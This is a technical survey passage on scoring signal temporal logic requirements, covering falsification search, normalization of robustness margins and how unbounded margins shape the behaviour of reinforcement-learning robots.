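For example, a car with five gears must always keep its gear below 6 and its speed below 130. The gear requirement can never fail, but its margin is only a few units, so it sets the ordinary score until the car is within a few units of the speed limit. If the search selects the speed requirement, the score is the speed margin as long as the gear requirement holds. For "or", the selected margin counts only at moments when the other parts are false. The score remains sound whichever parts the search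 selects. The definition covers all the operators except the general form of "until".

Some selections help more than others. Measuring the gear margin, for example, would not guide the search. ForeSee learns which selections to use through Monte Carlo tree search. Each path through the tree makes one selection at every "and" or "or" and ends at a single predicate. ForeSee briefly runs the optimizer on that predicate and measures how far its robustness fell, as a fraction of the largest value seen. It credits the result to every selection on the path, and later rounds favour the paths with the most credit while still trying the others. The number of paths equals the number of predicates, so the extra work grows in proportion to the length of the formula.

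In tests on 30 requirements, with 30 runs of up to 900 seconds for each, ForeSee succeeded more often than Breach on 25, and by at least 15 runs on 15 of those. On a version of the gear-and-speed requirement, Breach found at most two violations and ForeSee at least 29. Breach did clearly better on one requirement, in which every part had to fail and all were hard to violate. ForeSee wasted time choosing between the parts, because no single part was worth concentrating on.

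The rescaling result also held in the same tests for a requirement that speed stay below 135 and engine speed below 4,780 rpm. Breach performed worst when speed was multiplied by 100, which put both signals in the thousands, and best at factors of 0.01 and 0.1. ForeSee's success rate hardly depended on the factor.

### When every requirement must hold

Sato, Waga and Hasuo (2020), in *Constrained Optimization for Hybrid System Falsification and Application to Conjunctive Synthesis*, studied a task closer to that of a learning agent. They searched for an input that satisfies several requirements at once, which means maximizing the lowest of their robustness values. Their main example resembles breaking in a new car. Over 30 seconds, the engine must stay at or below 2,400 rpm and the speed at or below 60, but the car must reach third gear at some point. These requirements conflict because a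 car usually shifts up at higher road or engine speeds.

Early in such a search, the engine margin can hide the gear margin. In a case from Sato and colleagues, one input has an engine margin of −300 and a gear margin of −2, and another has the same engine margin but reaches third gear. Both score −300, so the search ranks them equally even though the second input has solved part of the problem.

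Taking the minimum can also rank the wrong input best, as in this comparison of three candidates. The last column gives scores from the method that Sato and colleagues used instead, and lower scores are better.

| Input | Engine margin | Speed margin | Gear margin | Minimum | Sum of ranks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full brake, no throttle | 1,400 | 59.9 | −2 | −2 | 7 |
| Moderate throttle, no brake | −9 | 2 | 1 | −9 | 5 |
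| A third input | −180 | 2 | −1 | −180 | 8 |

The minimum ranks the car with its brake fully on above one that misses a single requirement by only 9 rpm. Two missing gears count as a smaller failure than 9 excess rpm because 2 is less than 9.

The alternative, called multiple constraint ranking, treats one requirement as the objective and the others as constraints. For each constraint, the method ranks the candidates in the current batch by how badly they violate it, with those that satisfy it tied for first. It also ranks them by the number of constraints they violate. If at least one candidate satisfies every constraint, the method adds a ranking by the objective. A candidate's score is the sum of its ranks.

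With engine speed as the objective, the braked car ranks first on the objective and on speed, third on gear and second on the number of violations, for a total of 7. The car with moderate throttle ranks second on the objective and first on everything else, so it wins with a lower total of 5.

Each ranking compares values of a single margin, so changing that margin's unit has no effect. The order of two candidates can depend on which others are in the batch, so this does not contradict Weymark and Tsui's theorem, which concerns rankings that compare two trajectories by their own margins alone. This dependence also means that the method does not give a single trajectory the fixed reward that most reinforcement learning algorithms require.

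With the limit at 2,400 rpm, Breach found a satisfying input in 4 of 20 trials and the ranking method in 19. At 2,300 rpm, which is harder, Breach succeeded in none and the ranking method in 9. Sato and colleagues also ran Breach with the CMA-ES implementation that their method used. It then succeeded 7 times at 2,400 rpm and never at 2,300 rpm, so the implementation explains little of the gap. In a larger experiment with 60 trials, Breach succeeded 18 times and the ranking method 55 times at 2,400 rpm, compared with 0 and 37 times at 2,300 rpm. At the hardest setting, Breach's search tended to stall rather than run out of time, because the gear margin had come to dominate the score and was hard to improve.

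Breach and the ranking method performed similarly on a requirement with only one unit. The car had to reach a speed of 100 within 29 seconds and then slow to 65 during the last second. Breach succeeded in 51 of 60 trials and the ranking method in 54. This small difference fits the view that the ranking method's larger advantage elsewhere comes from mismatched scales.

These figures for the ranking method all use the best choice of objective. With gear as the objective, it succeeded in only 6 of 20 trials at 2,400 rpm and in none at 2,300. Sato and colleagues recommend choosing the requirement that seems hardest to satisfy. The method removes the dependence on units, but the designer still has to choose one requirement as the objective, and the formula does not indicate which.

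### Giving the search more than a score

More recent work provides the search with information that the robustness value leaves out. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues use a large language model as the optimizer. After each simulation, it receives the robustness, the names and values of the output signals, and the moment that determined the score. The model therefore still receives information about signals whose margins do not affect the score.

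A comparison with existing tools used 21 requirements from the 2025 round of ARCH-COMP, a competition for such tools. This approach needed the fewest simulations on average on 14 of them. On six requirements, the model typically found a violation with its first input, before it had received any robustness value. Those successes must have come from what the model could infer from the system description, such as that full throttle makes a car go faster.

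## Dividing margins by ranges, tolerances or observed values

Li and colleagues warned that an agent facing unequal scales may put all its effort into one subtask, and they rescaled their gripper's margins by hand. The general form of this remedy is normalization. The designer picks a positive number s for each predicate, called its scale, and replaces the margin h(x) with

h(x) / s

before taking any minimum or maximum. The scale has the same unit as the margin, so the unit cancels. If the delivery robot reports its speed in km/h instead of m/s, the speed margin and its scale both grow by a factor of 3.6, and the quotient stays the same.

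Puranic, Deshmukh and Nikolaidis (2022), in *Learning Performance Graphs from Demonstrations via Task-Based Evaluations*, explain the need for normalization with a driving example. They learn rewards from demonstrations and score each demonstration with a weighted sum of its robustness margins on several requirements. If a car's margin can reach at most 60 mph on a speed requirement and 1.6° on a steering requirement, speed can supply 97% of an equally weighted sum. If the score were the minimum of the two margins instead, steering would set it whenever the speed margin exceeded 1.6 mph. Dividing the speed margin by 60 mph and the steering margin by 1.6° gives both a maximum of 1.

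The algorithm from Puranic and colleagues combines the scores and also infers priorities from them, giving more weight to the requirements on which the demonstrations score higher. Without normalization, scale would count twice, because speed would have both larger scores and a larger weight. Puranic and colleagues avoid this by passing the scores through tanh, a bounded function, before combining them.

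### Keeping zero fixed

Normalized robustness is still sound because the scales are positive. Some other ways of bringing numbers to a common range can change the sign of a margin. One, common in machine learning, maps each variable linearly to the interval from 0 to 1.

Suppose a car's speed lies between 0 and 120 and must stay below 50, so its margin lies between −70 and 50. Its engine speed lies between 0 and 4,800 rpm and must exceed 2,700, so its margin lies between −2,700 and 2,100. The linear maps are

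(h + 70) / 120 for speed and (h + 2,700) / 4,800 for engine speed.

After scaling, the thresholds, where h = 0, are at 0.583 for the car's speed and 0.5625 for the engine. If a score of 0.57 comes from the speed, the car is 1.6 over its limit. If it comes from the engine, the requirement is satisfied by 36 rpm, so no single cut-off separates satisfaction from violation.

The minimum can also select the wrong predicate. If both requirements must hold and the margins are −1 for speed and 24 rpm for the engine, the mapped values are 0.575 and 0.5675. The score then comes from the engine requirement, which holds, and masks the speed requirement, which fails. The agent would be rewarded for revving the engine faster while still breaking the speed limit.

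Subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation can also change a margin's sign. If the delivery robot's clearance margin averages 0.4 m over its recorded runs, a safe margin of 0.2 m becomes negative. A linear map ah + b of the margin h preserves every sign only if a is positive and b is zero.

Positive and negative margins can still have different scales. The designer could divide the car's speed margin by 50 when it is positive and by 70 when it is negative, which gives values from −1 to 1 and leaves zero in place. Zhao and Campos (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning Agent Training with Goals for Real World Tasks*, make the slope of the robustness twice as steep inside a target region as outside it, to motivate the agent to enter.

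### Known physical ranges

If a variable x always lies between m and M, the designer can use s = M − m. This is in effect what Mehdipour, Vasile and Belta (2019), in *Arithmetic-Geometric Mean Robustness for Control from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, do. They map both the variable and its threshold c to the interval from −1 to 1 and take half the difference. Because the same map applies to both, the offset cancels and zero stays fixed:

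½ [(2(x − m)/(M − m) − 1) − (2(c − m)/(M − m) − 1)] = (x − c)/(M − m)

Mehdipour and colleagues call normalization "essential in practice". In their example, a robot's position lies between 0 and 10 and must exceed 5, while its battery level lies between 0 and 100 and must exceed 30. At position 6 with a battery level of 80, the margins are 1 and 50, so the robustness is 1. It would be the same at any battery level from 31 to 100, so it is a poor measure of how well the robot is doing.

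Dividing by the ranges turns the margins into 0.1 and 0.5, and position still sets the minimum. Battery levels from 31 to 39 now lower the score, but levels from 40 to 100 still don't affect it. Mehdipour and colleagues make those higher levels count with their other change, replacing the minimum with the arithmetic-geometric mean metric. The score is then √(1.1 × 1.5) − 1, or about 0.28, and rises to 0.37 with a full battery. Normalization also removes this metric's own dependence on units, because the 1 that the metric adds to each margin now represents the variable's full range.

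The scheme requires the designer to know the range of every variable. Chalupa and colleagues recommend it where operating bounds are known, and Ahmad (2026), in *Quantitative temporal logic for safe and robust planning, learning, and control*, assumes normalized predicates and thresholds for nearly every STL formula. Dhonthi, Schillinger and colleagues (2021), in *Study of Signal Temporal Logic Robustness Metrics for Robotic Tasks Optimization*, report that normalizing signals is "not straightforward" for robot arms because the boundaries of the workspace are hard to obtain. They tested several metrics on a simulated seven-jointed arm that had to reach three regions at set times, and found that the arithmetic-geometric mean is not guaranteed to converge unless the signals are normalized.

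A correct range can also be a poor scale for a strict requirement. In one of Zhao and Campos's tasks, a robot tilts a plate with a radius of 0.1125 m to keep a ball within 0.005 m of the centre. If the margin is 0.005 m minus the ball's distance from the centre, it is at most 0.005 m, and dividing it by the plate's radius gives at most 0.044. If this requirement were joined by "and" to another whose normalized margin can reach 1, the ball's position would set the score almost whenever both requirements held. Dividing by 0.005 m instead raises the maximum to 1, but gives a ball at the edge of the plate a normalized margin of −21.5, so this requirement would dominate whenever the ball was far from the centre.

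### Scaling after the minimum or maximum

The order of operations matters as well. *Requirement falsification for cyber-physical systems using generative models* describes a falsifier that trains a neural network to predict robustness. To help the network learn, the method converts robustness to a number between 0 and 1:

scaled robustness = 0 if ρ ≤ 0, and ρ / I⁺ otherwise

Here ρ is the ordinary robustness of the whole formula, and I⁺ is the largest margin the binding predicate can have, given the known ranges of the signals. Replacing negative values with 0 suits a falsifier, but an agent trained on this score would not learn how far it was from satisfying the formula.

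The method can distinguish the two meanings of a robustness of 45 in the earlier example, where the car must either keep its speed below 50 or exceed 2,700 rpm. If its speed peaks at 5 and its engine at 1,000 rpm, ρ is the speed predicate's margin of 45. The method divides this by 50, the speed predicate's own maximum margin, and gets 0.9. This reflects a car far below its speed limit better than 0.02, the result of dividing by 2,100, the largest margin that either predicate can have. A value of 0.02 would suggest that the car had almost violated the requirement.

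The method selects the binding predicate from the raw margins and only then divides. Normalization therefore doesn't affect which predicate sets the score, and the score can jump when a different predicate becomes binding.

| Peak engine speed | Speed margin | Engine margin | Select, then divide | Divide, then select |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,746 rpm | 45 | 46 | 46 / 2,100 = 0.02 | 0.9 |
| 2,744 rpm | 45 | 44 | 45 / 50 = 0.9 | 0.9 |

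In the second row, the engine margin is smaller and the speed margin is the same, so the car is no further from a violation, but its score rises from 0.02 to 0.9. Dividing each margin before taking the maximum prevents this, because the score then cannot rise unless at least one margin rises.

### The threshold as the scale

A designer who does not know the ranges can divide each margin by the size of its threshold, s = |c|, which is already in the formula. When c is positive, the requirement x ≤ c then has the normalized margin 1 − x/c, the fraction by which x falls short of its limit. For the delivery robot, the scales are 0.5 m for clearance, 1.5 m/s for speed and 0.5 m for the goal. Trajectory A scores 0.33 and trajectory B scores 0.07, and speed has the smallest normalized margin in both.

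Dividing a margin by its threshold is impossible when the threshold is zero. Puranic and colleagues, for example, require each of 16 laser distance readings on a simulated industrial robot to stay above 0. A threshold close to zero makes the normalized margin very large.

A margin divided by its threshold also depends on the scale's zero point. If a room must stay below 30 °C and is at 27 °C, the normalized margin is 3/30 = 0.1. In kelvin, the same temperatures give 3/303.15, or about 0.01, so the score still depends on the unit of temperature. Positions have the same problem, because moving the map's origin changes the thresholds but not the distances between objects.

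Dividing by very large thresholds causes a different problem, because normalized margins of similar size can respond very differently to the agent's actions. In the example from *Learning Model Checking and the Kernel Trick for Signal Temporal Logic*, dividing by the thresholds brings the margins of x ≥ 10 and x ≥ 10,000,000 to about −1 each. But raising x by 1 increases the first normalized margin by 0.1 and the second by only one ten-millionth. If "and" joins the two predicates, the second has the smaller normalized margin whenever x is positive and so determines the robustness, which means that raising x further barely increases the reward.

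### Engineering tolerances

The scale can instead be a change that matters in practice, such as the largest error the designer expects in that quantity. A normalized margin of 1 then means that the quantity can be off by that much before the trajectory violates the requirement.

If dividing each margin hᵢ by its scale sᵢ gives a robustness of r, the verdict stays the same under any disturbance that shifts each hᵢ by less than |r|sᵢ. Such a disturbance shifts every normalized margin by less than |r|, so the guarantee for ordinary robustness applies. The scales describe the relative sizes of the errors that the designer wants to guard against, and |r| measures how large a multiple of those errors the trajectory can withstand.

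The designer has to get these numbers from outside the formula, for instance from a sensor's accuracy or a road's dimensions. Puranic and colleagues do this when they set a threshold for lane keeping. A typical US highway lane is 3.66 m wide and a large vehicle is 2.13 m wide, which leaves about 0.76 m on each side. They let the car stray 0.3 m from the centre of the lane, to keep it close to the centre with a little room for error. A designer who needed a scale for the same requirement could use these figures to justify either 0.3 m or 0.76 m, which differ by a factor of about two and a half. A tolerance can also become outdated when someone replaces a sensor or loads the vehicle differently.

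### The gradient of the predicate

The same requirement can have many functions h, and dividing by the size of the gradient removes part of that freedom. For a small change δ in the state,

h(x + δ) ≈ h(x) + ∇h(x) · δ

The shortest δ that brings the right-hand side to zero has length |h(x)| / ‖∇h(x)‖. Dividing by s = ‖∇h(x)‖ therefore estimates the distance from the state to the boundary of the requirement. For linear predicates the estimate is exact, and the scheme is the same as dividing by the norm of the coefficients, as described earlier. The designer has to know the derivatives of h, and the scale changes from state to state.

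The estimate can be poor far from the boundary. Suppose the designer writes the delivery robot's goal requirement as 0.25 − g² ≥ 0 instead of 0.5 − g ≥ 0. Both inequalities hold in the same states, and the gradient of the squared version has size 2g.

| Distance to goal, g | True distance to the boundary, 0.5 − g | Estimate, (0.25 − g²) / 2g |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 m | −0.50 m | −0.38 m |
| 0.4 m | 0.10 m | 0.11 m |
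| 0.2 m | 0.30 m | 0.53 m |
| 0.05 m | 0.45 m | 2.48 m |

At the goal itself, the gradient is zero, so the estimate is undefined. Dividing by the gradient's size also gives the wrong margin when a predicate is flat at its boundary. For example, cubing the clearance margin h gives h³, whose gradient has size 3h² because clearance changes by one metre per metre of movement. Dividing h³ by 3h² gives h/3, which is linear in h again but only a third of the correct margin.

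As with linear predicates, the result still depends on the units of the state. One way to deal with this is to choose a scale sⱼ for each state variable xⱼ and use

h(x) / √(Σⱼ (sⱼ ∂h/∂xⱼ)²)

which has no unit. This helps when one predicate combines several variables. Suppose the robot's clearance must exceed 0.5 m plus the distance it travels in one second, so that h = d − 0.5 − v × 1 s. With scales of 1 m for distance and 0.2 m/s for speed, the denominator is √(1² + 0.2²), or about 1.02 m. The designer chooses the scales once for the whole state, instead of separately for every predicate.

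### Statistics from recorded trajectories

When nobody knows the ranges, the designer can estimate them from data. Zhao and Campos sample values of each variable from the agent's environment and set

s = largest observed value − smallest observed value

A system built at Microsoft turns goals written in near-natural language into a reward, so the user never has to choose a scale. Its developers report that scaling is "essential" for the method to perform well on real-world problems in general. They base this on practical experience and do not compare training with and without scaling.

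A scale based on observed values depends on how the agent behaved during data collection. If an untrained delivery robot moves at up to 0.3 m/s, its observed speed range is 0.3 m/s, which is far too small a scale once the robot has learned to drive at 1.4 m/s. The observed range can only grow as more samples arrive, and a single faulty reading can determine it. One reading of 30 m/s would make every scaled speed margin 20 times smaller than it would be with a range of 1.5 m/s. *Video2STL* (2026) reduces this sensitivity by scaling with a quantile of the absolute robustness in recorded data and then applying tanh. Any of these statistics can be zero, for example when a variable never changes in the recordings, so the designer needs to set a minimum scale.

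Equal spreads also do not guarantee that the score will guide the agent well. In Zhang and colleagues' falsification tests, multiplying the car's speed by 10 made it similar in magnitude to the engine speed and almost eliminated Breach's successes.

### Statistics that change during training

Updating the scales during training solves the problem of stale data, because the scales then reflect the agent's current behaviour. For example, each margin could be divided by its standard deviation s over the last 1,000 episodes, without first subtracting its average. But the reward for a given trajectory then changes as the policy changes.

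Suppose that early in training the scales for the delivery robot are 1 m for clearance, 1 m/s for speed and 0.5 m for the goal. Trajectory A scores min(0.2, 0.5, 0.6) = 0.2 and B scores min(0.6, 0.1, 0.6) = 0.1, so A ranks higher. The agent then learns to hold a steadier speed, and the standard deviation of the speed margin falls to 0.1 m/s. A still scores 0.2, but B now scores min(0.6, 1, 0.6) = 0.6. The ranking has reversed because the agent's driving became more consistent, even though the formula and the two trajectories stayed the same. If the agent starts to drive more like B, the standard deviations may change again.

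Many algorithms estimate the future reward from each state and reuse stored experience, and both go out of date when the scales change. The designer can store the raw margins and recompute the rewards, or set the scales from statistics collected during a warm-up period and then freeze them. Dividing the whole reward by one running scale is less disruptive, because at any given time all margins are divided by the same number, which doesn't change how their minimum ranks two trajectories.

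### Two reasonable sets of scales for the delivery robot

Two sets of fixed scales can differ even when both are well justified. One designer divides each of the delivery robot's margins by the largest value it can reach. In a corridor where the clearance margin cannot exceed 2 m, the scales are 2 m, 1.5 m/s and 0.5 m. Another designer divides each margin by a tolerance. People may step up to 1 m closer to the robot than expected, its controller holds its speed to within 0.2 m/s, and its estimate of the goal's position may be off by 0.5 m, so the scales are 1 m, 0.2 m/s and 0.5 m.

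| | Ranges: A | Ranges: B | Tolerances: A | Tolerances: B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clearance | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| Speed | 0.33 | 0.067 | 2.50 | 0.50 |
| Goal | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Normalized robustness | 0.10 | 0.067 | 0.20 | 0.50 |

The agent prefers A when margins are divided by ranges and B when they are divided by tolerances. Recording speed in km/h or distance in centimetres does not change any of these numbers.

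The ranking depends on the ratio of the clearance scale to the speed scale. Unless the goal margin sets both scores, A wins when this ratio is below 2 seconds and B wins when it is above. The ratio is 2 m ÷ 1.5 m/s, or 1.3 seconds, with the ranges and 1 m ÷ 0.2 m/s, or 5 seconds, with the tolerances. If the first designer moved the robot from the corridor to a hall where the clearance margin could reach 50 m, the range-based ratio would rise to 33 seconds and B would win. The robot needs no more clearance there than in the corridor.

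This ratio is the time τ that converted speed errors into position errors when robustness was a distance between signals. With normalization, the designer sets it deliberately instead of through the choice of units, and the formula does not determine its value. The tolerances are the better choice here if the aim is to withstand the errors the robot is likely to meet and the designer has estimated those errors well.

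## What an unlimited margin makes an agent do

Normalization makes margins comparable, but each margin can still grow after the agent has met the requirement. Surplus margin is the part of a positive margin beyond what the requirement needs. A predicate h(x) ≥ 0 is already satisfied when h(x) = 0, so its whole positive margin is surplus unless the designer wants extra room. How much surplus an agent seeks depends on whether robustness is the whole reward, one term in a sum, or a reward given at every step.

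### Robustness as the whole reward

If the designer rewards only the robustness of the whole trajectory, extra margin increases the reward only for the binding predicate, which is the one with the smallest margin. The agent raises that margin until another becomes the smallest, so it tends to even the margins out.

For the delivery robot, the goal margin cannot exceed 0.5 m, so the robustness cannot exceed 0.5. To reach that maximum, the robot must stop exactly at its goal, stay at least 1.0 m from obstacles and drive no faster than 1.0 m/s. The formula requires only 0.5 m of clearance and allows speeds up to 1.5 m/s, so the robot drives a third slower than it needs to. Clearance beyond 1.0 m does not increase the robustness. A predicate with a low maximum margin therefore limits how much extra margin the agent seeks on all the others.

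Taking the minimum can also leave an agent with no incentive to increase any margin except the smallest. *Ro-To-Go! Robust Reactive Control with Signal Temporal Logic* (Ilyes, Brudermüller and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with a planner that recomputes a robot's path as it moves. The robot starts 0.1 m from two obstacles, so the robustness of its whole trajectory can never exceed 0.1. Keeping the robot far from a person standing further along then doesn't raise the score, and the planner chooses a path that passes within 0.13 m of the person. When Ilyes and colleagues left the margins of past moments out of the score, the planner chose a path that stayed 0.79 m away.

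### Robustness added to a task reward

Designers often want the agent to save time or energy as well as satisfy the formula, so they add robustness to another reward. The agent can then earn more total reward by using extra time or energy to satisfy the formula by a wider margin than necessary.

Suppose a robot has to reach a point 20 m straight ahead, with an obstacle exactly halfway, and must stay at least 1 m from the obstacle. To keep the geometry simple, let its path consist of two equal straight segments, the first leaving the direct line at an angle θ and the second returning to it. Its closest distance to the obstacle is d = 10 sin θ, and its path length is 20/cos θ. If the designer weights the clearance margin by λ and subtracts the path length, the reward is

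λ(10 sin θ − 1) − 20/cos θ

Setting the derivative with respect to θ to zero gives 10λ cos θ = 20 sin θ/cos²θ, or

λ cos³θ = 2 sin θ

As θ grows from 0° to 90°, the left side falls and the right side rises, so the equation has exactly one solution, which is the maximum.

| λ | Closest distance to the obstacle | Path length |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.5 m | 20.0 m |
| 0.203 | 1.0 m | 20.1 m |
| 1 | 3.9 m | 21.7 m |
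| 5 | 7.4 m | 30.0 m |

The robot moves outward until another metre of clearance would add λ metres to its path. A path of 20.1 m is enough to meet the requirement, but with λ = 5 the robot drives almost 10 m further.

The weight λ alone determines the clearance. The required distance of 1 m does not appear in the equation for the optimum, because it only subtracts the same constant from every path's reward. If the designer changed the requirement to 5 m and kept λ = 1, the robot would still pass at 3.9 m and violate the new requirement.

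Tuning λ solves this problem for only one trip length. Setting λ = 0.203 gives 1 m of clearance on this trip. On a 40 m trip with the obstacle at the midpoint, the equation for θ is the same but every distance doubles, so the robot would pass at 2 m with λ = 0.203 and at 7.8 m with λ = 1. Normalization does not help either, because dividing the clearance margin by a scale has the same effect as dividing λ by it.

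The robot would gain nothing by passing at more than 1.5 m if the robustness also included a requirement whose margin could not exceed 0.5. The designer could also require positive robustness as a separate constraint, which would rule out the violation at λ = 0.1 but not the detour at λ = 5. Mehdipour and colleagues propose this kind of objective, with λ multiplying the cost instead of the robustness. In their experiments they set λ to zero, so no cost limited the surplus robustness.

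### Robustness paid at every step

When the agent receives robustness as a reward at every step, any positive margin adds up over time. Suppose a delivery robot has a robustness of 0.2 each second and the episode ends when it arrives. It earns 4 on a 20-second delivery and 12 on a 60-second delivery. Discounting limits the total, but the slower trip still earns more. If every episode has the same fixed length, the robot has no reason to delay.

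Surplus robustness at some steps can also make up for a violation at another. Nine steps at 2 and one at −3 add up to 15, while ten steps at 1 add up to only 10. Rewarding the change in robustness, as Krsmanović and Finkbeiner do, avoids both problems when there is no discounting.

Singh and Saha (2025), in *Reward Generation for Model-Free Reinforcement Learning from Formal Specifications*, use per-step robustness to train simulated robots to run, hop, walk and swim. The formula for one of them, the two-legged HalfCheetah, requires only that it exceed 0.1 m/s at some point in every window of ten time steps. After training on ordinary robustness, the robot averaged a margin of 7.3 m/s in 100 test runs, about 70 times the threshold. Here the designers want the surplus, because the benchmark's aim is to run as fast as possible. The formula does not state that aim, and the agent pursues it only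 because the margin has no limit.

Even here, more surplus was not always better. With Singh and Saha's own scoring rule, the robot covered an average of 416 m after one million training steps, with a standard deviation of 8 m. After two million steps, the average rose to 464 m, but the standard deviation rose to 206 m. The robot had become so fast that its front leg sometimes hit its back leg.

Per-step reward has the opposite effect when the score is negative, because each extra step lowers the agent's total. In another test, Singh and Saha raised the amount of progress required of the one-legged Hopper. It covered 15.9 m with a threshold of 0.1 and 20.7 m with a threshold of 0.5, but with a threshold of 1 it fell over in all 100 runs. They attribute the falls to the stricter requirement, which they say forces the robot to jump forward too fast. If falling ends the episode, another possible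 explanation is that falling early stops the negative rewards.

### How averaging pays for surplus

Several researchers have replaced the minimum to reduce masking. Their scores rise when a margin other than the smallest improves, which helps an agent that is making progress on one of several violated requirements. However, these scores can also reward the agent for exceeding requirements it has already met.

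The arithmetic-geometric mean of Mehdipour and colleagues uses the formula given earlier when every margin is positive. If any of m margins joined by "and" is zero or negative, the score is instead

(min(ρ₁, 0) + … + min(ρₘ, 0))/m

Surplus on one requirement therefore does not raise the score while another is violated, and starts to count once all of them hold. (Varnai and Dimarogonas print the violation case with max instead of min, presumably a misprint, since it would give violations a score of zero or more.) "Always" uses the same rule over time. A satisfied "eventually" requirement scores the average margin over the whole interval, with negative margins counted as zero. A signal with a margin of 0.5 at one of four moments and no positive margin at the others scores 0.125, while one with a margin of 0.5 at all four scores 0.5. Ordinary robustness is 0.5 for both. Averaging thus rewards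 the agent for satisfying an "eventually" requirement for longer than necessary.

Varnai and Dimarogonas designed an operator that rewards small amounts of surplus more than large ones. For positive margins, it is the weighted average described earlier. When the smallest margin is negative, they write rᵢ = (ρᵢ − ρ_min)/ρ_min and use

Σ ρ_min exp(rᵢ) exp(νrᵢ) / Σ exp(νrᵢ)

This value stays negative however large the other margins are, so the operator is sound.

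Singh and Saha's score starts from the plain average of n margins and subtracts a penalty for the gap δ between the largest and the smallest:

(ρ₁ + … + ρₙ − δ erf(μδ))/n

The error function, erf, rises from 0 towards 1 as its input grows, so the penalty removes a larger share of a larger gap. Here μ is 0.3, and a close, smooth approximation replaces δ. The result always lies between the minimum and the average.

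The table compares the four rules on two margins joined by "and", with ν = 3 for Varnai and Dimarogonas's operator.

| Margins | Minimum | Arithmetic-geometric mean | Varnai and Dimarogonas | Singh and Saha |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 and 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 0.2 and 0.3 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| 0.2 and 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.34 | 0.20 | 0.33 |
| 0.2 and 1.0 | 0.20 | 0.55 | 0.20 | 0.49 |
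| −0.2 and 1.0 | −0.20 | −0.10 | −0.20 | 0.17 |

Under the arithmetic-geometric mean, raising the second margin from 0.2 to 1.0 nearly triples the score, although the first requirement is no safer. Varnai and Dimarogonas's operator gives a score at most 9% above the smaller margin here, and it reaches that maximum when the larger margin is about 43% above the smaller one. Raising the larger margin further lowers the score. They prove that the score from any operator with all the properties they want must sometimes fall as a margin rises.

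In the last row, Singh and Saha's rule gives a positive score to a trajectory that violates a requirement. They accept this loss of soundness to get a smooth score, because no operator can be sound and smooth and also return ρ when every margin equals ρ. They argue that a reward need not be sound, since an agent can learn good behaviour from a specification too strict to satisfy, even if its score never becomes positive. This holds when the threshold lowers all scores together, but it does not address surplus on one requirement outweighing a violation of another. The problem rarely appeared in their tests. Agents trained with their rule broke a safety requirement once in 500 runs, 100 on each of five robots with safety requirements.

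Their results also show how taking the minimum of the margins limits surplus. The four-legged Ant must keep its height between 0.2 and 1 m, so its height margin cannot exceed 0.4 m. With ordinary robustness, it therefore gets no extra reward for moving faster than 0.6 m/s, which is 0.4 m/s above the required speed of 0.2 m/s. In the table below, the margin is ordinary robustness averaged over the run.

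| | Minimum: distance | Minimum: margin | Singh and Saha: distance | Singh and Saha: margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 35.0 m | 0.32 | 85.0 m | 0.30 |
| Humanoid | 6.7 m | 0.28 | 26.8 m | 0.27 |
| Walker | 8.6 m | 0.71 | 18.7 m | 0.59 |

The agents trained with Singh and Saha's rule went two to four times as far as those trained on the minimum, with slightly smaller margins. They met their safety requirements in all 100 runs, compared with 99 for the agents trained on the minimum, so the slower agents' extra margin brought no measurable gain in safety.

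### Surplus and success in learning

Varnai and Dimarogonas tested how the choice of operator affects learning. A simulated robot with a top speed of 1 unit per second had to visit each of two small circular regions at least once in every 4-second window of a 10-second run, while using little energy. One of the two ways to schedule the visits was infeasible because it required the robot to travel 1.11 units in one second.

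The learning algorithm tried random variations of the current policy and shifted the policy towards the better ones. In some settings a built-in controller also guided the robot towards the regions on a schedule. The table gives the share of 25 runs that found a feasible solution.

| Operator | No guidance | Weak guidance | Strong guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum | 84% | 100% | 100% |
| Arithmetic-geometric mean | 48% | 28% | 92% |
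| Varnai and Dimarogonas | 60% | 100% | 100% |

Varnai and Dimarogonas conjecture that the arithmetic-geometric mean did badly because it is "too rewarding" when margins increase. The algorithm penalized only negative robustness, so raising an already positive total would not have increased the robot's reward. Any excessive reward must have come from inside the formula, for instance from the "eventually" rule, which rewards staying in one region when the robot should be leaving for the other. They also suggest that the learning method works poorly when the score jumps, as the arithmetic-geometric mean does. With one margin at 0.5 and the other just above 0, the mean is about 0.22, but it drops to 0 when the second margin reaches 0. The experiment does not distinguish between the two explanations.

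In the successful runs, the paper's own operator reached satisfaction 20–25% faster than the minimum. Without guidance, it succeeded in 15 runs and the minimum succeeded in 21. With so few runs, that gap could be partly due to chance.

Rewarding surplus does not always make a search less successful. The operators ranked differently on another task, in which a simulated robot arm had to reach three regions at set times. Dhonthi and colleagues measured the share of attempts during the search that met every requirement. With Bayesian optimization, which builds a statistical model of the score to choose the next attempt, the share was 12.7% for the minimum, 20.0% for the arithmetic-geometric mean and 27.4% for Varnai and Dimarogonas's operator. With CMA-ES, the shares were 1.7%, 3.7% and 6.7%, respectively.

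### Protection against noise and model error

Extra margin is useful when the robot cannot follow its planned trajectory exactly. *Fast and Robust Temporal Logic Planning via ADMM-based Trajectory Optimization* (2026) gives the example of a robot whose state is uncertain, so it needs to do more than barely satisfy the specification. The paper tightens each predicate from h(x) ≥ 0 to h(x) ≥ ρ, where ρ is the chosen extra margin.

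The obstacle example shows how much extra margin might be worthwhile. Suppose the robot's actual closest distance differs from the planned distance by a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.3 m.

| Planned distance | Chance of passing within 1 m | Path length |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 m | 50% | 20.1 m |
| 1.5 m | 5% | 20.2 m |
| 1.9 m | 0.1% | 20.4 m |
| 3.9 m | practically zero | 21.7 m |

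The first 0.9 m of surplus removes nearly all the risk and adds about 0.3 m to the path. The next 2 m removes almost no further risk and adds another 1.3 m. A reward that is linear in the margin increases by the same amount for every metre, so a rate high enough for the first metre is too high for clearance farther out.

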